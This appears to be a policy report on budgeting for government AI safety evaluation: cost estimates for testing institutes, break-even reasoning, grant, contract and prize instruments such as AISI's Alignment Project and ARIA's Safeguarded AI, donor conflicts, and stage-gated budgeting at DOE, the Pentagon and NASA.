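The memo's annual estimate of $67 million to $155 million is easier to check against IFP's figure of $84 million, which lies inside that range. At $350,000 per post, the memo's 80 to 150 technical staff would cost between $28 million and $52.5 million, and the rest would have to cover support staff, computing and security. IFP's four groups of work imply about as many people as the top of the memo's staffing range. The agreement is reassuring, but both estimates used AISI for comparison, so they are not fully independent. Set-up and five years of full operation would together cost between $490 million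 and $1.05 billion.

Sources disagree about how hard the secure facility would be to build. The memo cites the view of Gladstone AI, a consultancy, that no existing data centre or AI company is secure enough and that reaching the necessary level will take new research. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), governments could use proven technology to build facilities now for running trained models under the fifth level of protection. RAND's design strictly separates parts of the system and uses data diodes, devices that let information flow in only one direction. RAND recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes.

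RAND's design would reportedly cost $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million at enterprise scale. RAND's own summary contains no dollar figures, so a budget should not rely on these until someone has confirmed them and their basis. Even if confirmed, they would predate the detailed design that RAND recommends, and estimates made that early tend to be the least accurate.

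RAND also acknowledges that its facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. These restrictions help protect a model but make it harder to test. IFP points out that evaluators must experiment with the tools and instructions around a model to find out what it can do, and fixed software would greatly limit such experiments. A government that budgets for a secure inference centre might find that its testers need a second, more flexible space, a cost that a bottom-up estimate would leave out.

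Some of the large sums proposed are requests with no visible costing. The New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, asks for $1.5 billion over five years for safety-critical neuro-symbolic AI, which combines the pattern-matching of current models with explicit logical rules. It justifies the sum by pointing to the unreliability of machine learning in sensitive uses, which is a reason to spend money on the problem but would support $500 million or $5 billion equally well.

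### Why testing is hard to cost

Staff pay is the largest cost and the hardest to predict. The companies that build AI models set the market rate for people who can test them. Estimates based on federal pay scales will be too low if nobody takes the jobs at those rates, but estimates based on market rates may be too high, because some specialists accept a lower salary to do public work.

Computing costs depend on the price of chips and how many the testers need. Renting 512 chips for a year would cost $11.2 million at an illustrative $2.50 per chip per hour, and $17.9 million at $4. IFP's allowance of about $5 million would rent roughly 230 chips for a year at the lower price. That seems plausible for a centre that mostly tests models through the companies' own systems, but low for one that runs several large models itself.

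The cost of running tests has no stable trend to extrapolate. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) was falling quickly, while the price of running the newest models was rising because they are larger and use longer chains of reasoning. A safety institute can't wait for prices to fall, as most buyers can, because its job is to test the newest models when they appear. A computing bill that started at $5 million and tripled every year would reach $45 million in the third year, nearly as much as the cost of IFP's four groups of work.

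Labour adds to the cost. IFP notes that evaluators read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. More capable models attempt longer tasks, which leave evaluators more to read.

IFP assumes that test suites "can run for many years before needing major updates", so an institute could hire most of its engineers early and later move them to other work. This is probably the weakest assumption in the estimate. IFP reported in August that the length of software tasks a model can complete doubles about every seven months, which is an elevenfold increase in two years. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which would be about a fiftyfold increase over the same period. A suite that separates strong models from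 weak ones today might soon be too easy for all of them. If so, the $24.6 million for developing evaluations would be a permanent cost, and the institute could not move the engineers to other work as IFP plans.

Free access to models can also hide costs. While a company donates the use of its models, the institute's accounts will understate the cost of testing, and the full cost will appear in the public budget only when the donation stops.

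### Working backwards from the loss

None of these estimates says how much a government ought to spend. To decide that, it would need to know how much harm the spending prevents, and nobody does. Break-even analysis avoids the problem by turning the question round and working out how much harm the spending would have to prevent to be worth its cost. The required reduction in risk equals the cost divided by the loss avoided:

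*required risk reduction = cost ÷ loss avoided*

To break even, a programme that costs $10 billion and guards against a $10 trillion loss has to lower the probability of that loss by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 1.0 to 0.9 per cent. Ten years of IFP's equipped CAISI would cost $840 million and have to lower the probability by 0.0084 percentage points, or about one chance in 12,000. People disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe, but they may find it easier to agree on whether a testing programme could plausibly lower it by that much.

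RAND researchers have applied this reasoning to AI in several reports. According to RAND, one from October 2025 examines what must be true for the benefits of preventing or responding to AI risks to justify the costs. *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (2026) applies break-even analysis to a national research programme under various assumptions about risks, benefits and costs, according to the summary reposted by Society Speaks (2026), a public discussion site.

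Preventing losses smaller than a catastrophe could also justify the spending. Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects AI to cause frequent accidents, as other complicated technical systems do. He cites scenarios that cost from millions to billions of dollars each, all well below the scale of a national disaster, and argues that enough of them could consume much of the benefit of AI. At $84 million a year, CAISI would break even by preventing one $1 billion accident every twelve years. People who find talk of extinction far-fetched could accept that calculation, but it assumes that a testing institute can prevent such accidents, many of which will come from careless use of a model that passed every test.

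The largest figures come from economists who put a value on human lives. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million per life that American policymakers use when they weigh safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. Spread over twenty years, this is $5,000 per person a year, or a little over 5 per cent of GDP. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

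Spending 5 per cent of GDP would be justified only if it removed the whole risk. If it removed a fifth, the same arithmetic would support spending about 1 per cent, which is around $300 billion a year for the United States and some 3,500 times IFP's figure. Jones also built a formal model, and in most of the cases he tried, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year was justified even if he gave no weight to future generations. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without considering the interests of people in the far future.

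Jones's $300 billion and IFP's $84 million are compatible because they measure different things. Jones estimates how much it would be worth paying for a reduction in risk, if one could be bought. IFP estimates the cost of a particular list of tasks and doesn't claim to know how much risk they would remove.

### The effect of the next pound

Jones acknowledges how little is known. He wrote that when he began, the question seemed "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics", according to the Indian newspaper DT Next. He later told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he could not give an exact figure. Danial Lashkari, a New York Fed economist who discussed the paper at a conference, praised it for taking on an important problem without good data, but also pointed to "huge uncertainty" about its main inputs.

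The results depend heavily on those inputs. *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, a summary by the investment commentator Klement, reports that the justified spending is 8.3 per cent of GDP a year if the risk is half as large as in Jones's main case. If the risk is unchanged but the spending removes only 20 per cent of it instead of half, the figure is 5.9 per cent. Placing value on the lives of later generations raises the justified spending to 29.5 per cent. These figures are second-hand, but one would expect the probability of disaster, the effect of the spending and the weight given to the future each to change the answer by a large factor, and economists have no good data on any of them.

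The most important estimate for setting a budget is the effect of the spending. A government choosing between $84 million and $10 billion needs to know what each extra pound or dollar would add, which can't be worked out from an average over the whole programme. The first $50 million might pay for tests that nobody else can run, while the last $50 million might pay for a fifth team working on the same problem. A break-even analysis of the whole programme can hide this difference, because a very good first part makes the total look worthwhile, so it is better to apply the formula to each addition separately.

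The formula also makes success look easier than it is, because the reductions in risk it requires are so small. A test reduces risk only if it finds a danger that others would have missed and somebody then acts on the finding. Suppose the chance of a $10 trillion loss is 1 per cent, the tests have a 10 per cent chance of detecting the cause in time, and the developer or the government has a 20 per cent chance of responding well enough to prevent it. These invented numbers multiply to a reduction of 0.02 percentage points, worth $2 billion. That would easily justify IFP's $840 million over ten years, but not a $10 billion programme. Doubling the chance that someone acts would double the value of every test, and might cost very little.

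A programme that passes a break-even test may not be the best use of the money, because the test doesn't compare it with alternatives. Vaccines, cyber defence or regulation might reduce the same risk more cheaply.

The shortage of people is a more immediate limit. IFP thinks research into backdoors and resistance to attack could absorb many more staff before returns fell. It may be right that there are enough problems to work on, but there may not be enough people who can solve them and would take a government job. If CAISI had a budget of $84 million but hired only 40 technical staff in its first year, their posts would cost $14 million, and it would have to leave most of its budget unspent or pass it to contractors who recruit from the same pool.

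IFP suggests ways round this, such as borrowing staff from universities and other agencies, and creating a foundation that could pay for fellowships with private money. It describes the loans as piecemeal, and Congress would have to pass a law to create the foundation. Most of the total depends on what a good evaluator costs and how many an institute can hire, and nobody will know either until an institute has tried to hire at the new salaries.

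## How should governments buy safety research and evaluation?

A testing institute that cannot hire enough specialists can pay other organisations to do the work. The form of payment determines who loses money if the work fails. Suppose a government funds a method for detecting deception in AI models that turns out to be useless. If it spent £1 million on salaries or a grant, it has lost that money, but if it offered a £1 million prize, it keeps the money and the competing teams lose what they spent.

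Suppliers who carry more of the risk need a clearer description of what they have to deliver. The table gives the usual terms of seven instruments, though governments often vary them.

| Instrument | Who bears the cost of failure | What the government must specify first | What it can check before paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | Government | Posts and salaries | Little, since wages come before results |
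| Grant | Government, if the research finds nothing | A topic and selection criteria | Spending and progress reports |
| Competitive contract | Supplier if the price is fixed, government if it covers the supplier's costs | The product and the test it has to pass | Whether the product passes |
| Flexible research agreement | Both sides, as negotiated | A goal and the early milestones | Each milestone |
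| Challenge prize | Competitors | A target that judges can measure | Whether an entry has hit the target |
| Advance purchase commitment (a promise to buy something not yet made) | Developers | Product, price and quantity | The finished product |
| Time-limited research organisation | Government and any other funders | One goal and an end date | Progress so far |

### Staff and grants

In-house staff are the easiest to redirect. If an institute learns that a new model is unusually good at hacking, it can assign people to study the model the next day without renegotiating a contract. Staff can also handle classified material that a government would not want to send to a contractor. But the government pays their salaries whatever they find, and it cannot easily shrink the team later.

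Grants suit alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, because researchers supply the ideas and the funder doesn't need to know what a solution looks like. Nobody could write a purchase specification for one project that AISI funds, which will test whether researchers can predict how a model develops during training and use that knowledge to steer it towards aligned behaviour.

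This project is part of the Alignment Project, AISI's flagship grant programme. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the programme opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million from a coalition that included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic and several philanthropic funders. Researchers could win up to £1 million each, and AWS offered up to £5 million of cloud computing credits.

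AISI's *How to apply* describes a two-stage application process. Applicants had six weeks to submit an expression of interest with a rough budget. AISI screened these for eligibility, then scored them on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor assigned by AISI. A panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the full applications.

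The two stages spare most applicants the work of a full proposal, but they make the first decision depend heavily on a short form. AISI planned one week for the first assessment. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. To finish in a week, reviewers would have had to read over 100 a day between them.

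The UK government announced the first 60 awards, across eight countries, on 20 February 2026. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI and further support from Microsoft and others, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. About one in thirteen applications had succeeded. The 60 projects would average £450,000 each if they shared the whole £27 million, but the actual average may be lower because the government described the money as "available" rather than awarded and promised a second round that summer.

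The second round did not open as promised. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to run other academic grants. Researchers planning to move into the field may care more about whether they can count on a second round than about the size of the first.

### What the Alignment Project pays for

The programme covers 100 per cent of eligible costs, for projects of £50,000 to £1 million that last four to six months. British research councils normally pay 80 per cent of a project's full cost. The university covers the rest, but a start-up or an independent team often cannot. Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, grantees can claim overheads at a flat 20 per cent of labour costs or submit their own calculation for review.

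AISI will not fund contingency, so a grantee that underestimates its costs has to cover the difference. The government still carries the risk that the research finds nothing. This division seems fair, since a team can control its spending better than its results.

AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee reports on its milestones. Suppose a six-month project costs £600,000, paid in equal instalments. If the team abandons it after two months, AISI has spent £200,000 and keeps the other £400,000. If the team keeps working and finds in the fifth month that its method fails, AISI will have paid almost all of the money. Monthly payment protects the government if a team stops working, but not if the team's idea fails. A funder that paid only for success would get very cautious proposals.

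These payments require the grantee to report on its progress but may not require it to reach the milestone, so they are not quite milestone payments. AISI's application guidance doesn't specify whether a team that reports missing a milestone still gets paid. AISI also reviews a final report to check whether the team has met all the agreed outcomes, but by then it has probably paid most of the grant. Because AISI pays in arrears, a small team has to cover a month's wages before any money arrives, though AISI may make one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

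Excluding training costs is harder to defend. The government presented the programme as a way to expand the field, but AISI expects teams to have the skills they need already. Griffin reports that the winners include mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists, so the programme may draw in experts from neighbouring subjects, but it will do less for people who need a year to learn the skills.

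An earlier AISI scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, funded research on protecting society from risks such as deepfakes, misinformation and cyberattacks. Ministers announced £8.5 million for it in May 2024, and it opened that autumn under a new government with £4 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. AISI expected to fund about 20 projects with up to £200,000 each and planned to make the first awards in February 2025. The other £4.5 million would follow in later phases. Splitting the money let AISI see the first proposals before it committed the rest, but Computer Weekly mentions no result that the first phase had to achieve.

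### Safeguarded AI and the £18 million award

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave itself much more freedom to change course. It planned to spend £59 million over four years on "gatekeeper" AI, according to *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). A gatekeeper would use a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid to prove that another AI system's decisions were safe before anyone acted on them. One part of the programme would build the mathematical tools, another would train AI systems to use them, and the last would apply the results in industry.

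ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), divided funding for the training part into two phases. Up to five teams would share £1 million and spend three and a half months writing detailed plans. ARIA would then give a single non-profit organisation £18 million to do the work in 2026 and 2027, though it warned that it might fund nobody. Applicants for the large award also needed other funders to promise at least £3.6 million, a fifth of ARIA's contribution. The winner would have proposed its own technical milestones and agreed them with ARIA at the start, which is a sensible way to specify research that the funder doesn't fully understand yet.

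ARIA cancelled the £18 million award shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme director, David Dalrymple, explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities he had meant to pay for, and that ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. When he mentioned this, the chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

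The £18 million stayed in the programme. Nora Ammann, who had by then replaced Dalrymple as director, wrote in the revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that ARIA had moved the money to the mathematical tools, which now have a wider scope and a faster timetable. She wrote that the thesis had also changed because countries had become less likely to agree in time on the gatekeeper approach, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

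ARIA also dropped a planned second call for industrial applications and let the existing projects finish. It is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, according to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*. The programme total is still £59 million.

The phased design limited the risk to taxpayers, because ARIA spent at most £1 million on proposals before it decided against spending £18 million. But applicants bore some of the burden, as they were preparing plans of 30 to 50 pages and seeking £3.6 million in outside commitments when ARIA withdrew the award. The teams building the tools also lost the non-profit that was due to approve their requirements in May 2026 and take over their code in 2027.

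ARIA's selection criteria would not have produced this decision. They concerned the quality of the applicants, but the decision depended on whether anybody still needed the work. Dalrymple described a quick decision by a few insiders and mentioned no outside check on either the cancellation or the new use for the money. A sceptic could reasonably say that ARIA showed it can stop an award but not that it can give up a budget. Still, many public bodies would have let the competition finish because they had announced it.

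ARIA can check the new cybersecurity work more easily than work under the old plan. Under the rolling call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, teams work in eight-week cycles and produce software with security proofs that a computer can verify. A separate team then attacks the software, which is useful partly because the proofs rest on assumptions about how the software will run.

### Contracts and flexible agreements

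In a competitive contract, the government describes what it wants and suppliers bid to provide it. A fixed price puts the risk of cost overruns on the supplier, who will usually charge more in return. The government can refuse to pay for work that fails the agreed test.

In 2025, the EU's AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, in six lots. Five covered types of risk, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and the sixth was for software to test AI agents. Separate lots let a small group of biologists bid for the work it understands without hiring cybersecurity experts. But they also fix the list of risks at the start, so covering any other risk requires a new tender.

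The hard part of buying a test suite is deciding whether to accept it. If the suite finds no dangerous abilities in a model, the model may be harmless or the suite may be poor, and the buyer can't tell which from the result. One solution would be to try the suite on models whose abilities the buyer already knows, including one that the buyer has trained to have a dangerous ability the suite should detect. The buyer would then need in-house experts with almost enough skill to build the suite themselves.

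Some American agencies can use "other transactions", legally binding agreements that fall outside most federal procurement rules. The two sides negotiate the milestones, how to split the costs, and who owns any inventions. NASA used such agreements to pay cargo companies as they reached milestones. They suit companies that refuse to adopt the government's accounting rules. They also suit work whose later steps depend on the earlier ones, such as most AI testing. But officials give up the protection of standard terms and have to negotiate with companies that know far more about the technology.

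### Prizes and promises to buy

In a prize competition, the government pays only if somebody succeeds. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million in 2004 for a driverless vehicle that could finish a desert course. No vehicle finished, so DARPA paid nothing. A year later it offered $2 million, and a team from Stanford won. The prize was easy to judge because anyone could see whether a vehicle had crossed the finish line.

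Only a few questions in AI safety are clear enough to suit a prize. The Institute for Progress proposes prizes for AI verification, technology that would let companies or countries check how others use AI chips without seeing their secrets. Its simpler prizes would go to teams that could, for example, work out from a data centre's power use what kind of job the chips were running. Philanthropists could provide the money, and CAISI would run the competitions.

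IFP also proposes a more elaborate contest in which each team would get a small computing cluster and a research budget. The teams would make mock agreements about how to use their clusters, and could win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. This would be a realistic test, since anyone who signed a real agreement would have reasons to cheat. But the organisers would pay for the hardware and research whether or not the technology worked, which would remove most of the financial advantage of a prize.

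IFP proposes that a new AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, oversee both contests. The consortium would also give grants, share hardware and coordinate a pilot data centre where outsiders could verify what computing is done. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. IFP's optimistic estimate is that barely 50 people worldwide work on verification. A prize might attract newcomers, as IFP hopes, or it might split the existing researchers into teams that can't share what they learn.

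Under an advance purchase commitment, developers also bear the cost of failure, but the buyer promises to purchase a product in quantity. IFP recommends one for broad-spectrum antivirals, which would work against many viruses. Such a drug would have an obvious use for years after its approval. AI tests go out of date much faster, so the government might have to buy a useless test suite or break its promise. A commitment might work better for something that stays useful longer, such as time in a secure computing facility.

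### Organisations built around one goal

A focused research organisation is a non-profit team that pursues one technical goal for a few years and then closes or hands over its work. It suits projects too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. IFP suggests creating one to translate hundreds of millions of lines of insecure but widely used code into a safer programming language before 2030. It also wants the US National Science Foundation to consider verification research for its X-Labs initiative, which supports similar organisations.

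The funders bear nearly all the risk, and they have to choose the goal well because the organisation exists only to pursue it. The end date is their main protection, but it could easily slip because by then the organisation will have equipment, as well as staff and supporters who want it to continue.

Governments don't always want the work they fund to have an end date. ARIA asked applicants for its cancelled £18 million award how they would secure money after the programme finished. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit, and the government has not announced when it will close. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, noted that the announcement gave no director, site or start date, and no period over which the £100 million of public money would be spent. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees a deliberate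 strategy of creating AI institutions outside existing departments. Such institutions may hire faster than a ministry, but someone will have to keep funding them or close them.

A body like AISI should probably test new models with its own staff, fund open questions through grants, and buy well-defined components under contract. Prizes could help with narrow tasks such as breaking a model's safeguards, where judges can see whether an attack worked.

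### Suppliers who also work for the companies

Few organisations can test the most advanced models, and the developers are natural customers for all of these organisations. If an evaluation firm earned £4 million a year from AI developers and £1 million from a government, it would have more to lose by displeasing the developers than by displeasing the government, even if its staff were entirely honest.

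Since 2002, American law has barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies whose accounts they audit. A government could write the same rule into its contracts for testing AI models, but with so few suppliers it might get no bids. A weaker rule, which might be more practical, would make bidders disclose their income from developers and bar them from testing models from any company that had paid them in the previous year or two. The government could also repeat a sample of each supplier's tests itself.

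Some proposals would also bring the government closer to the companies. IFP wants CAISI to place staff inside the leading AI companies and sign contracts that could subsidise computing for their alignment teams. This would give CAISI a much better view of models that the public hasn't seen. It would also make CAISI a funder of companies it tests, and give it an interest in showing that its subsidies had worked. The proposed verification consortium has a similar weakness, because companies would help to design the system that checks on them. IFP argues, probably correctly, that the government lacks the expertise to build equipment that fits real data centres without the companies' help.

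### Gifts from the companies

Companies also contribute directly to public safety work. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide the new lab with £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Stan also reported that Nvidia had pledged $250 million of computing to British AI safety research.

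The face value of such gifts probably overstates what the companies give up. If a company spends 40p to provide what it sells for £1, an invented but plausible ratio, £100 million of credits costs it £40 million. The lab can spend credits only on the donor's products, so it can't use them to pay a biologist or rent a building. The Alignment Project is stricter and does not let grantees claim in-kind contributions as costs.

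The best argument for the gifts is that they give the lab access to the powerful models it needs for sensitive biological work, a use that a company might not offer ordinary customers at any price. It also seems fair that companies whose products could make biological attacks easier should help pay for the defences. No single company controls what the lab can use, because OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals and Google DeepMind will also work with the lab. Mia Glaese, a research executive at OpenAI, defended the company's gift to the Alignment Project by arguing that no organisation could solve the hardest problems alone and that independent teams should test different approaches.

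Critics can reply that a lab that builds its methods around donated models will find it hard to criticise the donors or leave them when the credits run out. Close personal ties add to the worry. Matt Clifford, who praised the biosecurity lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. That doesn't mean he did anything improper, but it makes it harder for outsiders to believe that the two sides negotiated at arm's length.

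How much this matters depends on what the recipient does. The biosecurity lab will look for new diseases and speed up work on vaccines, so its findings will rarely embarrass OpenAI or Anthropic. AISI has a greater conflict of interest, because it tests both companies' models while they help to fund its grants. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding and less than a tenth of AISI's annual research budget. The money is for outside researchers rather than AISI's testers, which reduces the conflict. But AISI's rules for the first round let each funder score applications by its own criteria, so a company could favour research that suits it.

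AISI could limit donors' influence by pooling company money, keeping donors out of decisions about what to fund, and publishing the terms of each gift, including any right to see results before publication. It should also pay for its own tests of a donor's models wherever the company will sell it access, even if the company offers access free.

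## How does a staged and gated budget work?

A gated budget lets a government put off most of the decision about how much to commit to a whole programme until it knows how well the work is going. This decision is separate from how to pay for each piece of work.

A government planning a hypothetical £100 million secure facility for testing AI models could approve all the money at the start. Or it could approve £10 million for a detailed design and a working prototype, let security experts attack the prototype, and then decide whether to approve the other £90 million.

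### From plan to decision

Planners first divide the project into stages. The best place for a gate is just after a small amount of spending has settled a major uncertainty. For example, the £10 million prototype shows whether the security design works. If the first £10 million went on land and foundations instead, the government would learn almost nothing before deciding whether to spend the rest.

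Splitting a project into smaller parts also limits how much can go wrong at once. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026), the rulebook for the department's large construction projects, gives an example of four related projects that might cost between $245 million and $500 million in total. Each gets its own baseline when its design is ready, and until then the department budgets for it at the top of its range. By the time all four have baselines, the total is $460 million. The department warns that splitting a project can increase overheads.

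Officials then set the baseline, and the timing affects how much the project's cost later appears to have grown. Suppose a minister announces a £60 million facility and the design team raises the estimate to £100 million. If officials set the baseline at that point and the facility finally costs £105 million, the official cost growth is 5 per cent. Measured from the announcement, it is 75 per cent. But a baseline set on the first day would be an unfair test, because nobody could have known enough by then to estimate the cost well.

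Somebody has to write the gate criteria before the stage begins, since a team that has already spent £10 million will be tempted to describe whatever it achieved as the goal. The criteria also need to be specific, because almost any project could pass a gate that required only "satisfactory progress". For the facility, they might be that professional hackers fail to extract a model from the prototype in six weeks, that evaluators can run their usual tests on it at no less than half the normal speed, and that the remaining work will cost no more than £100 million.

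The government must also name the person who decides whether to release each stage of money. The project's director is a poor choice, and so is a minister who has just publicly announced the project. The decision-maker needs the legal power to hold money back, because a panel that can only advise leaves the decision with whoever it advises.

People outside the project check its cost before the decision. If the team expects the remaining work to cost £90 million and the outside reviewers expect £120 million, the decision-maker has to choose a figure and should explain the choice in writing. The higher figure would fail the £100 million criterion.

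The authority can then release the money, change the project or stop it. It might, for example, approve a smaller facility, or allow another £5 million and four months to repair the prototype. Stopping costs money too, because the government may have to compensate contractors and dispose of equipment. If the plan has no budget for closure, stopping looks more expensive than it should.

### Four official systems

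The US Department of Energy (DOE), the Pentagon, NASA and the British government all use some version of these steps. Their gates have different names and don't line up exactly, so the table matches them only roughly.

| System | Start work on a need | Choose an approach | Fix the baseline | Start building or producing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOE | Critical Decision 0 | Critical Decision 1 | Critical Decision 2 | Critical Decision 3 |
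| Pentagon | Materiel Development Decision | Milestone A | Milestone B | Milestone C |
| NASA | Key Decision Point A | Key Decision Point B | Key Decision Point C | Key Decision Point C |
| UK government | Strategic Outline Case | Outline Business Case | Full Business Case | Full Business Case |

### The Department of Energy's Critical Decisions

DOE builds nuclear plants, laboratories and supercomputing centres. Its current rules, Order 413.3C, replaced Order 413.3B on 5 August 2026. They apply in full to construction and equipment projects above about $50 million. Each Critical Decision allows the department to commit more resources.

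At Critical Decision 0, officials approve only a very rough cost range and a statement of need that doesn't name a particular building or technology. At Critical Decision 1, they choose an approach and approve a preliminary cost range. This approval releases money for design. If the top of that range later grows by more than half, the department has to reconsider its choice of approach.

Critical Decision 2 fixes the total cost, completion date and scope. DOE treats this baseline as its commitment to Congress and normally can't request construction money without it. For the more hazardous nuclear facilities, engineers must finish at least 90 per cent of the design before this decision. Other designs must be mature enough to support a baseline with 70 to 90 per cent confidence. Critical Decision 3 starts construction, and Critical Decision 4 confirms that the finished project meets its minimum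 performance targets.

DOE's Office of Project Management does the outside cost checks:

- Before Critical Decision 0, it reviews the cost range of any project of $1 billion or more.
- Before Critical Decision 1, it reviews the estimate for projects of $300 million or more, makes its own, or does both. The threshold was previously $100 million, according to the explanatory page *Independent Cost Review / Estimate*.
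- Before Critical Decisions 2 and 3, it has to produce a full independent estimate.

The order is inconsistent about which projects need the full estimate. Its tables of requirements set the threshold at $100 million, but its list of the office's duties sets it at $300 million. The CAISI+ centre proposed in the Federation of American Scientists memo would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, so if DOE built it, the centre would need the full estimate under the tables but not under the list of duties.

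If a project can't meet its baseline, the programme office must investigate the causes and propose corrections. The project then goes back to the authority that approved it, which has to end the project or set a new baseline. The Deputy Secretary, the department's second most senior official, must approve any total cost increase above $250 million or half the original cost, whichever is smaller. A $200 million project can therefore grow by 50 per cent without the Deputy Secretary's approval, while a $2 billion project can grow by only 12.5 per cent.

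Some spending avoids the later gates. The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) can order equipment with long delivery times before it sets a baseline, and it can pour concrete before Critical Decision 3 if the design is mature enough. A project that uses alternative financing leaves the system after Critical Decision 1. DOE's *Budget Planning, Formulation, Execution, and Departmental Performance* (2026) also lets it pay for leased supercomputers from annual appropriations, which the White House reviews through the ordinary budget. A testing cluster that DOE leased might never require an independent estimate.

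The order does not cover grants, but they can go through a similar check. The U.S. Department of Energy (2025) described how its clean energy demonstrations office would assess a project's management and costs together, using federal staff and contractors from outside the project's decision-making chain. A funder of AI safety grants could do the same for its largest awards.

### The Pentagon's milestones and the Nunn–McCurdy law

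The Pentagon's largest weapons programmes pass three milestones. At Milestone A a programme begins to mature its technology, at Milestone B it begins full development against a formal baseline, and at Milestone C it begins production. Before each milestone, the programme needs an independent estimate of its whole-life cost. The Pentagon's Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation either produces the estimate or approves one from a military service's cost agency.

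Congress changed the thresholds for some of these rules in the defence act that became law on 18 December 2025 (McCarter & English, *FY2026 NDAA*). The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) says the act raised the cost levels that define a major defence programme, so fewer programmes will face the strictest requirements. The consultancy HKA reports increases from $115 million to $275 million for research spending and from $540 million to $1.3 billion for procurement, but applies them to "major systems", a separate legal category. If HKA is right, the change may have little effect on which programmes need an independent estimate at each milestone.

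The act also created portfolio acquisition executives, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Officials who oversee a group of related programmes could move money from a weak one to a stronger one, which might make it easier to end the weak one. But they might also be reluctant to report a failure in their own portfolio.

The 1982 Nunn–McCurdy law covers the years between milestones. It requires the Pentagon to compare the cost of each unit, such as one aircraft, with the original baseline, which is the first one the Pentagon approved, and with the current baseline, which is the latest.

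| Type of breach | Rise above the current baseline | Rise above the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Critical | 25 per cent | 50 per cent |

Congress added the comparison with the original baseline in 2006. Without it, a series of smaller increases could add up to a large one without ever being classed as critical. Suppose the unit cost rises by 24 per cent, the Pentagon approves a new baseline, and the cost then rises by another 24 per cent. Neither rise is critical against the baseline in force at the time, but together they put the unit cost 54 per cent above the original baseline, which is critical.

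After a significant breach, the Pentagon has to notify Congress. After a critical breach, it has to end the programme unless the Secretary of Defense certifies within 60 days that the programme is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do the job, that the cost office has judged the new cost estimates reasonable, that the programme matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it, and that its managers can control costs. The programme also loses its latest milestone approval and has to get it again.

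Unit costs can be misleading because they can rise even when total spending falls. Suppose development costs $2 billion and each of 100 aircraft costs $80 million to build, for an average of $100 million. If the Pentagon cuts the order to 50, total spending falls from $10 billion to $6 billion, but the average rises to $120 million, which counts as a significant breach.

### NASA's 70 per cent rule

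A NASA project goes through a key decision point before each new phase of work. The most important is Key Decision Point C, where NASA commits to a cost and launch date and allows the project to start final design and construction. NASA's associate administrator makes these decisions for the largest projects, and the heads of its mission directorates make them for most others.

For projects that will cost more than $250 million over their lifetime, NASA normally expects the commitment at this point to have a joint confidence level of 70 per cent, meaning a 70 per cent chance of finishing within both the cost and the schedule. If cost and schedule risks were unrelated, a project would need about an 84 per cent chance of meeting each target, because 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.70. Delays usually cost money, so the two risks move together and the required figure for each is between 70 and 84 per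 cent.

The decision-maker can approve a lower confidence level but must give written reasons. NASA may also give the project manager a smaller budget, with at least 50 per cent confidence, and keep the difference in reserve. This discourages a project from spending its safety margin just because it exists.

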